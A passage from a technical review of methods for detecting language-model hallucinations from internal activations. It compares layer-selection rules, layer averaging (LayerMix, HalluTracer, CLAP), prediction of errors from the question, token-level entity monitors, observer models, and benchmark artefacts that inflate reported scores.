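| Largest training gradient relative to the probe's weights | 0.688 | 0.769 | 0.771 | 0.818 |
| Most consistent training gradients | 0.603 | 0.729 | 0.744 | 0.744 |

A poor criterion can lower AUROC by more than 0.1, but the new rule is only slightly better than validation loss, the obvious alternative. On Llama, the two are within 0.001 of each other. The rule's advantage was larger on summaries, where its average AUROC was 0.608 for Llama and 0.771 for Mistral, compared with 0.591 and 0.712 for validation loss.

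The rule selects a layer without labels, but training the probe still requires them, so a developer can set some aside to compare layers. Measuring the dimension at all 32 layers took about 10 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for training a probe at each one, so the rule saves little time. It is probably most useful as a safeguard when labelled data are too scarce to compare layers reliably.

The evidence that the first peak reflects abstract meaning is also thin. Wang and colleagues trained probes at the selected layer of Llama-3.1-8B and at the three layers on either side, on tasks such as sorting news by topic and spotting sentences with one word replaced. The selected layer usually did best, but only by tiny margins. On news topics, all seven layers scored between 0.983 and 0.984. A better test would compare the middle peak with the late one.

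### Reading the end of the first sentence

In Wang and colleagues' results for Llama, the choice of token mattered more than the choice between the better criteria. Using the last token of the answer's first sentence instead of the last token of the whole answer raised the average AUROC by 0.15 for Llama, but by only 0.016 for Mistral.

The difference comes from how the two models finish an answer. Wang and colleagues asked for brief answers and allowed up to 30 tokens. Mistral usually stopped after one sentence, while Llama often kept writing until it reached the limit. When asked where in Missouri a radio station was, Llama answered "The Ozark Mountains", then restated this in a full sentence and began the same sentence again. By the last token, the activation reflected the repetition as well as the answer. In other cases Llama changed the subject or contradicted itself.

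The remedy is a simple rule that finds the first full stop in the text, ignoring those in decimals, initials and abbreviations such as "Dr." On average, it helped every detection method in the study, including those that don't use activations.

Much of the gain for Llama may therefore come from cutting off text the model should not have written, which a better stopping rule might also have done. The approach also assumes that the first sentence contains the answer. In a long reply about night shifts and memory, the invented study might not appear until the fourth sentence, and a monitor that reads only the first would miss it.

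### LayerMix: averaging the best five layers

Instead of choosing one layer, a monitor can combine several. Lee and colleagues' method, LayerMix, works as follows:

1. At every layer, train a logistic regression with a strong penalty and measure its AUROC by five-part cross-validation on the training data.
2. Keep the five layers with the highest scores. These are usually neighbours.
3. Train a new probe at each of the five layers, using all the training data.
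4. For a new answer, average the five predicted probabilities of an error.

Scoring the layers takes about 30 seconds for 5,000 examples, and training the final probes takes another five seconds. The monitor reads all five activations while the language model runs normally, so it needs no extra pass through the model.

Across the nine combinations of model and dataset, LayerMix had an average AUROC of 0.954, compared with 0.952 for the best single layer and 0.941 for the middle one. Out of 1,000 pairs of one false and one true answer, LayerMix would misrank about 46, compared with 48 for the best layer and 59 for the middle one. The gain over the best layer is tiny, and Lee and colleagues describe the main benefit as not having to know which layer is best. The gain over the middle layer is more useful, because LayerMix raised 15 to 20 per cent fewer false alarms at a recall of 90 per cent.

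The comparison with the best single layer may slightly understate LayerMix's advantage, because Lee and colleagues picked that layer after seeing the results, while LayerMix's selection used only the training data. They don't give a score for a single layer chosen by cross-validation, which most developers would use instead.

A small calculation shows why averaging adds so little. Suppose that each layer's score is a signal plus noise, that every layer alone has an AUROC of 0.80, and that the noise in any two layers has a correlation of ρ. Averaging K layers leaves the signal unchanged and multiplies the variance of the noise by

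ρ + (1 − ρ)/K

If the correlation ρ between the layers' noise is 0.9, averaging five layers raises the AUROC to 0.81, and averaging 32 raises it only to 0.812. If ρ were 0.5, averaging five layers would raise it to 0.86. Neighbouring layers of the residual stream contain much of the same sum, so their noise is probably highly correlated.

Averages of three, seven and ten layers scored almost the same, at 0.952, 0.953 and 0.952. Averaging all the layers lowered the score to 0.944 because it gave the weak early layers as much weight as the good ones. Compared with the best single layer, the average of all layers scored lower on TruthfulQA (0.916 against 0.940) but slightly higher on FaithDial (0.958 against 0.954).

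### HalluTracer: averaging every layer

HalluTracer skips the selection step and averages all the layers. At each layer, Guo and colleagues train a logistic probe on the output of every attention head at the answer onset, and keep the head whose probe best separates the training examples. They repeat this on three random resamples of the training data and average the results. The layer's score L is the probe's output w·h + b, before the logistic function. With m layers, the final score is

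(L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₘ) / m

Choosing the heads carefully mattered little. In a variant that averaged probabilities, randomly chosen heads came within 0.007 AUROC of the best ones. Replacing the heads with the residual stream made almost no difference on two benchmarks and improved results on the third by about 0.02.

Guo and colleagues then asked whether unequal weights would work better than a plain average. Fisher's discriminant gives the weights with the highest signal-to-noise ratio, which is the gap between the two classes' average scores, measured in standard deviations. The Fisher ratio is this highest signal-to-noise ratio divided by the plain average's, so a ratio of 1 means that no other weights would improve on the plain average.

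Any weighted combination of layers is the plain average plus some differences between layers, so unequal weights can help only if those differences contain information that the average lacks. For Llama-2-7B on the HELM benchmark, the best combination of differences had a signal-to-noise ratio 0.57 times that of the average. If the noise in the two had been uncorrelated, the squares of their ratios would have added, and the Fisher ratio would have been √(1 + 0.57²), or 1.15. The measured value was 1.04, so most of the information in the differences was already in the average.

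Across the 18 combinations of model and dataset, the Fisher ratio on the training data ranged from 1.02 to 1.12. On held-out data, the plain average retained at least 91.7 per cent of the fitted combination's signal-to-noise ratio. The mean AUROC was 0.897 for the plain average, 0.896 for the fitted combination and 0.875 for a single layer chosen on the training data.

The fitted weights did no better overall because researchers have to estimate them. Fisher's formula needs 528 variances and covariances for 32 layers and 2,080 for 64. When Guo and colleagues estimated the weights from one-sixteenth of the training data, the weighted average had a lower AUROC than the plain average in every case, by up to 0.092. Shrinking the covariance removed nearly all of this loss, but the best gain over the plain average was then only 0.006, even though the researchers chose the amount of shrinkage using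 the test data.

HalluTracer also had the highest AUROC in 23 of 24 comparisons with five other detectors. But in three of its four benchmarks, the prompt supplies a statement for the model to read. On those benchmarks, HalluTracer at the answer onset is evaluating text the model has just read rather than predicting an error the model is about to make.

TruthfulQA was the only dataset that used answers the models wrote themselves. HalluTracer's AUROC on it ranged from 0.71 to 0.81. It beat SIVR-PD, which learns how to combine layers, on five of six models. Its average lead over all six was about 0.014, no larger than the typical variation between parts of the data (0.013 to 0.044). Guo and colleagues didn't compare plain averaging with single layers or fitted weights on TruthfulQA, so the strongest evidence for plain averaging comes from statements supplied to the models.

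Lee and colleagues found that averaging every layer was worse than using the best one, while Guo and colleagues found that it was better. The results may differ because the probes read different amounts of information. Guo and colleagues made the comparison with probes that each read a single attention head. A head typically outputs about 128 numbers, which is only a small part of what the model has computed, so other layers can add what one probe misses. Lee and colleagues' probes read all of the roughly 4,000 numbers in the residual stream, which leaves less for other layers to add. Guo and colleagues also had residual-stream probes, and comparing their average with a single layer would have tested this explanation, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

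### CLAP: learning which layers to use

With fixed weights, a monitor combines layers the same way for every answer. If one kind of error shows up in early layers and another in late ones, a better monitor might use different layers for different answers. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) argues for analysing layers and tokens jointly because the location and strength of the useful signals vary between answers.

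Cross-layer attention probing (CLAP), developed by Suresh and colleagues, learns such a combination. It takes the activation from every layer at the end of an answer, compresses each one to 128 numbers, and treats the layers as a sequence, much as a language model treats the words of a sentence. A small transformer (the type of network that language models use) computes how much attention to give each layer, and a linear classifier turns the result into a score.

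Suresh and colleagues tested CLAP on answers that five models wrote themselves. For all five, CLAP had a higher average AUROC than a linear probe on the last layer, but only by 0.001 to 0.025. The last layer is often a weak choice, so part of this gain might come from reading a better layer.

Suresh and colleagues also compared CLAP with stronger alternatives on unfamiliar types of question, using 20 pairs of training and test data. In four of the five models, CLAP's AUROC was 1.3 to 3.6 per cent higher than that of the layer that was most accurate on the training topic. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was 1.6 per cent lower. CLAP also beat a majority vote across layers in every model, by 1.3 to 5.9 per cent. However, they didn't test an average like LayerMix's, which keeps the difference between probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 that a vote discards.

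The CLAP paper tested whether the attention itself helped by compressing every layer in the same way, joining the results into one long list and training a linear classifier on it. With Llama-7B, this simpler probe was slightly better on familiar questions, scoring about 0.83 on trivia against CLAP's 0.82. CLAP did a little better on one of two unfamiliar tests, but both methods scored below 0.58 there, not far above guessing.

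Lee and colleagues trained CLAP on their own prewritten answers. It scored 0.928, below the middle layer's 0.941, and did worse than LayerMix in all nine combinations. The comparison somewhat disadvantages CLAP because Suresh and colleagues designed it for generated answers. CLAP also had less training data, because Lee and colleagues split the data into three parts for it instead of five.

### When averaging is enough

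Averaging is enough when the monitor will judge text similar to its training data and the individual probes are already good. With a few thousand labelled answers, a developer can choose about five layers by cross-validation and give them equal weight. With only a few hundred, the ranking of layers is unreliable, so the middle layer is a sensible default for probes on the residual stream. For weaker probes, such as those on single attention heads, averaging across every layer is worth the small amount of extra computation.

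A learned combination is easiest to justify when the monitor will be used on new topics or must detect several kinds of error. Even then, the developer should check that it beats an average of the same layers, trained on the same answers.

That comparison is still missing for answers that a model writes itself. It should also include the middle layer and the average of all layers, with the same kind of probe for each. If the best layer differed between invented names and wrong dates, that would be a good reason to try CLAP. Otherwise its extra parameters, about a million in the version for Llama-7B, would probably add little.

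## Reading the signal before, during and after an answer

A monitor reads activations at a chosen layer and token, and the choice of token limits what it can detect. When a user asks about night shifts and memory, the activation at the start of the answer reflects only the prompt. A monitor there can estimate how likely the model is to make a mistake, but not where in the answer it will occur. Once the model has written "Hartwell", a monitor can score that name. After the answer is complete, a second model can read the whole text, even if the first model is available only through a company's interface that hides its activations.

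Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next, even though the activation at the start of the answer is identical. Suppose a model has a 70 per cent chance of error on half of its questions and a 30 per cent chance on the other half. Even a monitor that estimated these chances exactly from that activation would have an AUROC of only 0.70. With chances of 90 and 10 per cent, it would reach 0.90. A monitor that reads the answer itself doesn't have this limit.

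If the model always picks its most probable next token, the question determines the answer, so random sampling no longer limits how accurate a monitor can be before the answer begins. But the monitor still has to predict the result of computation that the model hasn't done yet.

### Predicting errors from the question

HalluTracer also reads the start of the answer, but mostly to judge statements that the prompt already contains. In *DRIFT*, Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) predicted errors in answers the model had not yet written. They fed the activations of the question's tokens at one layer into a small transformer, which outputs the probability that the model will answer correctly. For training, each model answered every question once, and GPT-4o compared the answers with reference answers. The table shows average AUROCs for three models with 4 to 7 billion parameters.

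| Questions | Monitor, question only | Monitor, question and answer | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| NQ-Open (web searches) | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| MMLU-Pro (professional exams) | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| WebQuestions (people and places) | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

Reading the answer as well raised the AUROC by only about 0.04. The question-only monitor beat semantic entropy in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, even though semantic entropy requires generating several complete answers. These scores are somewhat inflated, because Bhatnagar and colleagues used the best layer for each combination. When they fixed the layer for Qwen2.5-7B and tested the question-only monitor on datasets it hadn't been trained on, most AUROCs were between 0.72 and 0.88.

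Bhatnagar and colleagues propose using the score to route questions. The model starts answering while the monitor runs. If the risk is low, the user sees the answer. If it is high, the system sends the question to a stronger model or to one that can search documents. They say the monitor needs less than 0.1 per cent of the computation used to generate one token. That seems optimistic for their larger versions, which have up to 30 million parameters (0.4 per cent of a 7-billion-parameter model) and process every token of the question, but the delay would still be hard to notice.

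They set aside the lowest-scoring fifth of the trivia questions, and report that Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy was 91.6 per cent on the rest, compared with 85.7 per cent on all of them. But a table in the same paper gives the model's accuracy on that dataset as 56.7 per cent, so the size of the gain is uncertain. They didn't measure the accuracy of a complete system with a second model.

Better evidence for routing comes from Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*. They trained linear probes to predict each model's success from its activations at the end of the prompt, then used the predictions to choose a model from a pool for each problem. On a set of competition mathematics problems, this matched the accuracy of the best single model at up to 70 per cent lower cost.

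### What the question gives away

An even simpler monitor can predict errors on some new topics. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's activations at the last token of each question. They took the difference between the mean activation for questions the model went on to answer correctly and the mean for those it got wrong. They fitted this direction on trivia and tested it on other subjects, such as which country a city is in.

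They compared it with two alternatives. One was a classifier that saw only the question's text, as summarised by a separate OpenAI model. The other was asking the answering model how confident it was, from 0 to 100 per cent. The table gives AUROCs averaged over six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

| Test questions | Direction | Question text | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, as in training | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
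| Birth years | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Olympic medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| School mathematics in words | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

On trivia, the text classifier did slightly better than the direction, even though it had no access to the model's activations. It could do this by learning which topics the model tends to get wrong. That knowledge was much less useful on new subjects, where the direction usually did better. This suggests that the activations also contain information about what the particular model knows.

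The direction seems to measure something like familiarity. The questions that some models answered with "I don't know" tended to have the lowest scores. Among the birth years that Mistral-7B got right, Darwin's and Einstein's had the highest scores. But the question about A. A. Milne also scored high, and the model gave his birth year as 1892 instead of 1882. A score for the question therefore gives little warning that an answer about a famous author will have one wrong digit.

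Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured how well a monitor can predict a model's errors from the question alone. They trained a classifier on question embeddings from a sentence encoder with 22.7 million parameters, which is too small to store many facts. The classifier predicted Llama-3-8B's errors with AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.83 on six datasets.

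The highest of these scores was on ParaRel, a set of factual questions whose error rate varies greatly by topic. A probe on Llama's activations scored 0.89 there, only 0.06 higher. When Seo and colleagues tested on topics excluded from the training data, the encoder's score fell to 0.58 and the probe's to 0.70. Shortcuts therefore explained much of the original score, but the probe's lead doubled to about 0.13, which is harder to attribute to the wording of the questions.

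Researchers can check whether a probe relies on a specific shortcut by using that shortcut as a baseline. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.88 for a linear probe that predicts whether a model's code will pass its tests, compared with 0.66 for prompt length. This shows that the probe uses more than length, though it could still be detecting types of problem.

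A shortcut can be useful. If a model often invents references, a warning on every request for references is better than none. But a monitor that relies on this shortcut would give the same warning when the model can correctly cite a famous study as when it will invent "Hartwell and Osei".

### When the model still has to work out the answer

Predictions made at the start of an answer seem to get worse when the model reasons at length before answering. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B on mathematics at three levels of reasoning effort and took the most common of five answers as the model's final answer. Accuracy rose from 86.6 per cent at low effort to 92.0 per cent at high effort, but the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64.

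The natural explanation is that the result depends more on steps the model has yet to take. However, a small neural network using the same activations scored 0.76 at high effort, so some of the information may still be present in a form that a linear probe can't use. The evidence for this is weak, because the network did much worse than the linear probe on a separate set of problems, where the task was to predict how often the model would succeed.

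The weak transfer from trivia to school mathematics is a different problem. Directions that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained on the mathematics problems did reasonably well on them. The activations therefore contain a useful signal for mathematics, but it doesn't lie along the trivia direction.

One way around these limits is to update the prediction as the answer grows. Bhatnagar and colleagues trained a monitor on MMLU-Pro questions with complete answers, then tested it on only the first part of each answer. AUROC rose steadily as they included more of the answer, and was 0.049 higher with the full text than with the first 5 per cent. But a later prediction leaves the system less chance to do something other than answer.

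### Marking false words as the model writes

A single score for the whole answer is of limited use when a long reply contains forty correct details and ten false ones. Obeso and colleagues address this with a token-by-token monitor that scores entities, their term for names, dates, citations and similar details. A label can apply to the exact tokens an entity occupies, whereas a claim may be spread across a sentence and is often complete only at the end.

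To collect examples, they started with 2,280 prompts from an existing dataset, LongFact, and wrote about ten times as many new ones. The new prompts asked about specialist topics, famous people, references and court cases. Each prompt ended by asking for as many specific details as possible, which gave the models many chances to invent things.

Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the entities in each answer, searched the web for them, and labelled each one "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". Obeso and colleagues counted the last two as hallucinations, so a true detail that the search couldn't confirm could be counted as a hallucination.

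To check the labels, a human annotator searched independently and agreed with 84 per cent of a sample of 50. In a second check, on paraphrased Wikipedia passages with 904 inserted errors, the labelling system caught 80.6 per cent of the errors but also flagged 15.8 per cent of the unchanged entities.

### Why one token can carry the error

If the training objective requires a high score on every token of a false entity, the monitor learns to treat harmless words as signs of error. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final "02" is wrong. "Born in" would fit just as well before the correct year, and "20" would also be correct if the person was born in 2004.

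Obeso and colleagues' objective therefore has two parts:

loss = (1 − ω) · Σᵢ cᵢ · BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω · Σₛ BCE(yₛ, max pᵢ in s)

BCE(y, p) is the logistic-regression penalty for predicting p when the label is y. The first sum covers every token i, with label yᵢ and predicted probability of error pᵢ. The weight cᵢ is 10 inside a labelled entity and 1 elsewhere, because most tokens are outside any entity. The second sum covers every entity s and uses only the highest-scoring token in each.

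Suppose the date is wrong and the monitor gives "born", "in", "20" and "02" scores of 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.90. These scores are sensible, but the four token penalties add up to 8.4 before weighting. The entity penalty is only 0.1, because one high score is enough to keep it small. If the date were correct, the entity penalty would be small only if all four scores were low.

During training, ω rises from 0 to 1. The monitor first learns from every token, which gives it plenty of feedback, and then learns mainly from the most informative token in each entity. In testing, an entity's score is again the highest score among its tokens.

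Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, found a similar concentration in the output probabilities. They studied RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked the parts of answers that a supplied text didn't support. Entropy distinguished the first token of an unsupported passage from supported text with an AUROC of nearly 0.8, but the AUROC for later tokens was only slightly above 0.5.

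The error comes at the end of "born in 2002" but at the start of an invented surname such as "Hartwell". In both cases, the informative token is probably the one where the model commits to a particular detail. After "Hart", the rest of the name is easy to predict, so low entropy there doesn't mean the name is real. Snel and Oh didn't test activations, which might retain the signal for longer.

A monitor also has to detect where each entity begins and ends, because the text has no entity labels while the model is generating it. *Features as Rewards* (2026) describes a system with two separate probes. One predicts whether a token belongs to the same entity as the token before it, and the other predicts whether the complete entity is a hallucination.

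### How well the token monitor works

Obeso and colleagues tested a linear probe and a stronger version with low-rank adapters (LoRA), small sets of extra weights in the layers before the probe. The table gives results for Llama-3.3-70B. Recall is the share of false entities the monitor catches at a 10 per cent false-positive rate, except in mathematics, where it evaluates whole solutions.

| Test | AUROC, semantic entropy | AUROC, linear probe | AUROC, with adapters | Recall, linear probe | Recall, with adapters |
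|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 65% | 72% |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 65% | 71% |
| Trivia | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 86% | 95% |
| Mathematics | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 69% | 65% |

In a long answer with forty correct details and ten false ones, the linear probe would catch six or seven of the false details and wrongly flag about four of the correct ones. These flags could help a reader decide what to check, but they aren't reliable enough to use for deleting text automatically. Obeso and colleagues say the monitor isn't ready for production use.

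The adapters improve detection but change the model's activations, and therefore what it writes. A penalty on changes to the model's output probabilities can limit this. With a suitable penalty, the adapted monitor for Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.89 on long answers, and the model's score on a general knowledge test stayed about the same.

Errors in the labels make all these scores harder to interpret. Suppose a fifth of entities are false and the labelling system makes mistakes at the rates measured on the Wikipedia passages. Out of 100 entities, it would mark about 29 as hallucinations, including 13 that were actually correct. If the mistakes were otherwise random, even a monitor that perfectly separated false entities from correct ones would have a measured AUROC of only 0.75. With a different share of false entities, this could rise to about 0.82 at most.

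The linear probe's 0.87 is higher than that. Either the labels are more accurate on real answers than on the altered passages, or the probe has learned to predict some of the labelling mistakes. The second is plausible for obscure facts. If a real researcher has almost no presence online, the search may find no support for the name, and the language model may barely recognise it. Flagging the name would then count as correct, even though the researcher is real.

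### Transfer to other answers and other models

Monitors generalize better from long answers to short ones than from short to long. For Llama-3.1-8B, linear probes trained only on long answers came within 0.05 AUROC of trivia-trained probes on trivia answers. On long answers, probes trained only on trivia trailed those trained on long answers by about 0.10, and more trivia examples didn't close the gap. This is unfortunate because trivia answers are much cheaper to label.

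The monitors also worked on text from other models. Obeso and colleagues trained monitors with adapters for five models and tested each one on the other models' answers. AUROCs were typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of those on the model's own answers. A monitor for Mistral-Small-24B also did about as well when trained on labelled answers from Llama-3.1-8B as when trained on Mistral's own.

The monitors could also detect wrong solutions to mathematics problems, although their training labels covered only factual details. Obeso and colleagues suggest that the monitors may have learned a more general signal of correctness. Solution length may also contribute to this result, because a solution's score is that of its highest-scoring token. Longer solutions have more chances to produce a high score, and harder problems usually need longer solutions.

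The method focuses on entities, so it doesn't target false claims about how real entities are related. In "Marie Curie discovered penicillin", for example, the person and the drug are both real, but the relation between them is false. The labelling system sometimes marked a whole phrase in such cases. The method also doesn't target faulty reasoning or contradictions of a supplied document.

### Having a second model read the answer

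Once the answer is complete, the monitor can use a different model from the one that wrote it. In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) gave a separate "observer" model a source text followed by a continuation, without having it generate any text. To detect contextual hallucinations, a linear probe used the observer's activation at the final full stop to predict whether the source supported the last sentence.

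Two of the datasets used news articles with summaries. OpenAI models rewrote one sentence of each summary, either keeping strictly to the article or adding an invented detail. The third dataset, ContraTales, has short stories whose endings may contradict an earlier fact; for example, a bald character goes for a haircut.

O'Neill and colleagues report F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of alarms that are correct). The probe scored 0.99 and 0.97 on the news datasets and 0.75 on ContraTales. With a larger observer, Gemma-2-27B, the ContraTales score was 0.84. If half of the endings are contradictions, flagging every story gives an F1 of 0.67, so 0.75 is a modest result.

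The news scores probably overstate how well the probe detects hallucination. The test paired answers from a prompt that asked for invented details with answers from one that forbade them, so the probe could succeed by detecting new information. A probe trained on one news dataset did almost as well on the other, but similar instructions produced the invented details in both.

When O'Neill and colleagues ran the probe on a million unrelated passages, repetitive text scored lowest. This suggests that the probe's direction partly measures novelty. That would help with summaries but less with contradictions, because a new detail, such as a story's first mention of a haircut, doesn't necessarily contradict anything.

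In a more realistic test, *Grounding Probes* applied observers to 2,700 real answers from RAGTruth, written by six models including GPT-4, and reported AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.89. Part of this performance came from differences between the models, whose hallucination rates ranged from 9 to 56 per cent, so an observer could raise its score by recognising the style of an unreliable model. When scored separately on each model's answers, the best observer averaged an AUROC of 0.86.

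The observers don't seem to need training examples from the model they evaluate. Leaving one model's answers out of training changed the AUROC on those answers by about 0.02 at most. But all six models date from 2023, so a much newer model might make errors that are harder to detect.

For this task, reading the whole answer was clearly better than reading one token. On 5,000 training examples, averaging over the answer gave AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.80, while the second-last token gave 0.63 to 0.70. The last token before the answer gave 0.52. A low score makes sense there because the observer hasn't yet seen the answer, but 0.52 is strangely low. Hallucination rates differ so much between RAGTruth's three tasks that knowing the task alone would give an AUROC of about 0.73 on the test set. The 5,000 examples may have had a different mix of tasks.

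Elaborate features don't seem necessary. Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, combined eighteen kinds of measurement from observer models, including how strongly each attention head attended to the source. One of the eighteen was an existing hallucination detector's score, so the system doesn't rely on activations alone.

Seven observers with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters had best AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.84 on RAGTruth, so size hardly mattered. These scores were lower than those of the simple probes in *Grounding Probes*, although the two studies used different test sets. On HaluEval, which has artificially created errors, all seven observers scored above 0.99. On a collection of unfamiliar datasets, they scored only 0.73 to 0.77 and were less accurate than an existing fact-checking model. Singh and colleagues attribute this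 mainly to longer source texts.

### Why a probe can work on another model's text

When a probe detects contextual hallucination in another model's text, a simpler explanation than a shared internal signature of hallucination is that the observer model compares the source with the answer. Both are in its input, so it needs no information about how the writer model produced the answer. The probe then detects a mismatch between two texts, and its success is little evidence about whether hallucination looks the same inside every model or whether the writer model internally represented its answer as invented.

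Probing the observer's activations can still work better than asking the observer directly. *Grounding Probes* also asked each observer whether the answer contained anything unsupported. The replies had AUROCs of only 0.42 to 0.73, at least 0.17 below the probe on the same model. The paper tried only one prompt, so a better one might narrow the gap.

Factual errors are harder to detect because the observer has no source to compare with and can rely only on its own knowledge and on how plausible the text looks. Obeso and colleagues found that monitors on larger models did better, and that all monitors did better on answers from smaller models. They suggest that a large model may state correct facts that a smaller one doesn't know and so can't distinguish from inventions. Smaller models may also make more obvious errors.

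A model computes the same activations for a given conversation whether it wrote the words or someone else supplied them, but the kinds of errors differ between the two cases. This may explain why Obeso and colleagues' monitors transferred between models, while the direction that Lee and colleagues derived from prewritten answers failed on answers the model wrote itself. Obeso and colleagues trained and tested their monitors on errors that language models make naturally, whereas prewritten false answers include many that the model would never have chosen.

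A second model is therefore most useful for checking answers against documents, or when the writer's activations are unavailable. It is slower than a probe on the writer because it has to process the whole text, which took 60 to 198 milliseconds per answer in *Grounding Probes*, depending on the observer's size. An observer may also have trouble detecting factual errors, since a real but obscure paper on night shifts may be as unfamiliar to it as the invented study by Hartwell and Osei. Adding search results to its input would turn the problem into one of contextual hallucination, but would require the search that the monitor was meant to avoid.

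## Whether high test scores show that errors are detected

A probe can do well on a paired-answer test without detecting falsehood, because the false answers may be worded differently from the true ones. Suppose a benchmark includes a question about how night shifts affect memory. The true answer is "Studies disagree, and the effect is probably small", and the false answer is "Night shifts cut recall by 40 per cent". If the benchmark's true answers tend to be more cautious than its false ones, a probe that has learned only to recognise caution will rank most pairs correctly. It will be little help in detecting an invented citation, because real citations are just as specific.

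The way researchers build these datasets makes such differences likely. In *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write false answers and then filtered them. The true answers in the question-answering part come from an older dataset, HotpotQA, where an answer is usually a few words long. One question asks which city two skyscrapers are in, and the false answer is a full sentence that places both in Albany. If the true answer is just "New York City", a probe can tell the two apart by length, although the researchers thought the false answers looked very similar to the true ones.

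### What PARALLAX tested

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) argue in *PARALLAX* that artefacts like these explain much of the field's apparent progress. They tested 22 detection methods on six datasets with Llama-3.3-70B, and a few of the methods on 11 other models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. Four of the datasets supply prewritten answers: HaluEval, TruthfulQA, the medical set MedHallu and a set of legal questions. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe the other two, RAGTruth and HaluBench, as live-generation tests, in which the model writes its own answers, which are then labelled.

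The control was a text baseline without a language model. It represents each answer by its words, giving rare words more weight, and measures how similar two answers are.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu also introduced a probe called DRIFT, which is unrelated to Bhatnagar and colleagues' monitor of the same name. It averages the activations over the answer's tokens at four layers between relative depths of 0.60 and 0.85, subtracts each layer's average from that of every later layer, and applies logistic regression to the differences. "Layer-difference probe" is a clearer name. The table gives AUROCs for this probe and some of the other methods on Llama-3.3-70B.

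| Method | HaluEval | MedHallu | TruthfulQA | Legal | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text baseline | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.89 | – | 0.77 |
| Layer-difference probe | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| SAPLMA, as logistic regression | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Probe on the variance of ten sampled answers | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
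| Contradictions among ten sampled answers | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Average log-probability | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that high scores on prewritten answers mostly reflect wording. On HaluBench, the two supervised probes scored as high as 0.91, and both averaged 0.88 across the 12 models. On RAGTruth, the paper states that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57, which would mean none of them worked, but the scores in its results table range from 0.39 to 0.78.

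The most direct evidence comes from a second run on HaluEval, in which Llama wrote its own answers and the layer-difference probe's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. Differences in wording probably explain part of the drop, but the errors also changed. ChatGPT had invented the original false answers on request, whereas the new ones were Llama's own mistakes, which may be harder to detect however they are worded.

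### What the text baseline measures

The formula for the text baseline compares the false answer with the reference answer, so it gives one number per pair. Both answers in a pair would then have the same score, and the AUROC would be 0.5. To get 0.98, Hussain and Kantarcioglu must have computed something else, perhaps the similarity of each answer to the reference. But that baseline would use the reference answer, so a high score would show only that false answers differ from the reference, as expected. It would not show that someone could detect them from the wording alone.

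A fairer baseline would be a classifier trained only on the words of the answers and tested on new questions. Such a classifier might well score highly on HaluEval because of the difference in length, so the conclusion about this dataset could be right even though the original baseline doesn't establish it. However, SAPLMA's score of only 0.54 is puzzling, because a supervised probe should be able to learn differences in wording if they reveal the label.

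Hussain and Kantarcioglu suspect a method of exploiting the wording if its AUROC is within 0.05 of the text baseline's. But two detectors can have the same AUROC and use different information. Adding the activations to a text classifier and checking whether its predictions improve would be more informative. Hussain and Kantarcioglu also apply their rule unevenly, because they count the layer-difference probe's result on TruthfulQA as a genuine signal even though it beat the baseline by only 0.04.

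### Who wrote the answers

Only about 6 per cent of the items in HaluBench are answers that models wrote freely. *Lynx* (Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues, 2024) assembled the dataset of about 15,000 items from six sources. The 900 freely written answers come from RAGTruth. About 10,000 items are question-answering items from HaluEval. Another 4,000 come from four datasets on finance, medicine and reading comprehension, where half the answers are the original correct ones and half are versions that GPT-4o altered slightly to make them wrong.

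The AUROC of 0.91 on HaluBench therefore mostly reflects performance on prewritten answers. If the 500 items were a random sample, about two-thirds came from HaluEval, which Hussain and Kantarcioglu dismiss as contaminated. This would explain why a layer-difference probe trained on HaluEval transferred better to HaluBench (0.725) than to any other dataset. It might also explain why 20 training examples were enough for nearly full performance on HaluBench, since a probe can learn something as obvious as answer length from very few examples.

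Older models, not Llama-3.3-70B, wrote the free-form answers in RAGTruth, and the human labels apply to those answers. If Llama only read them, the test used it as an observer model. If Llama wrote new answers, the labels don't apply to them, and most methods would score close to 0.5 however good they were.

### How much 500 answers can settle

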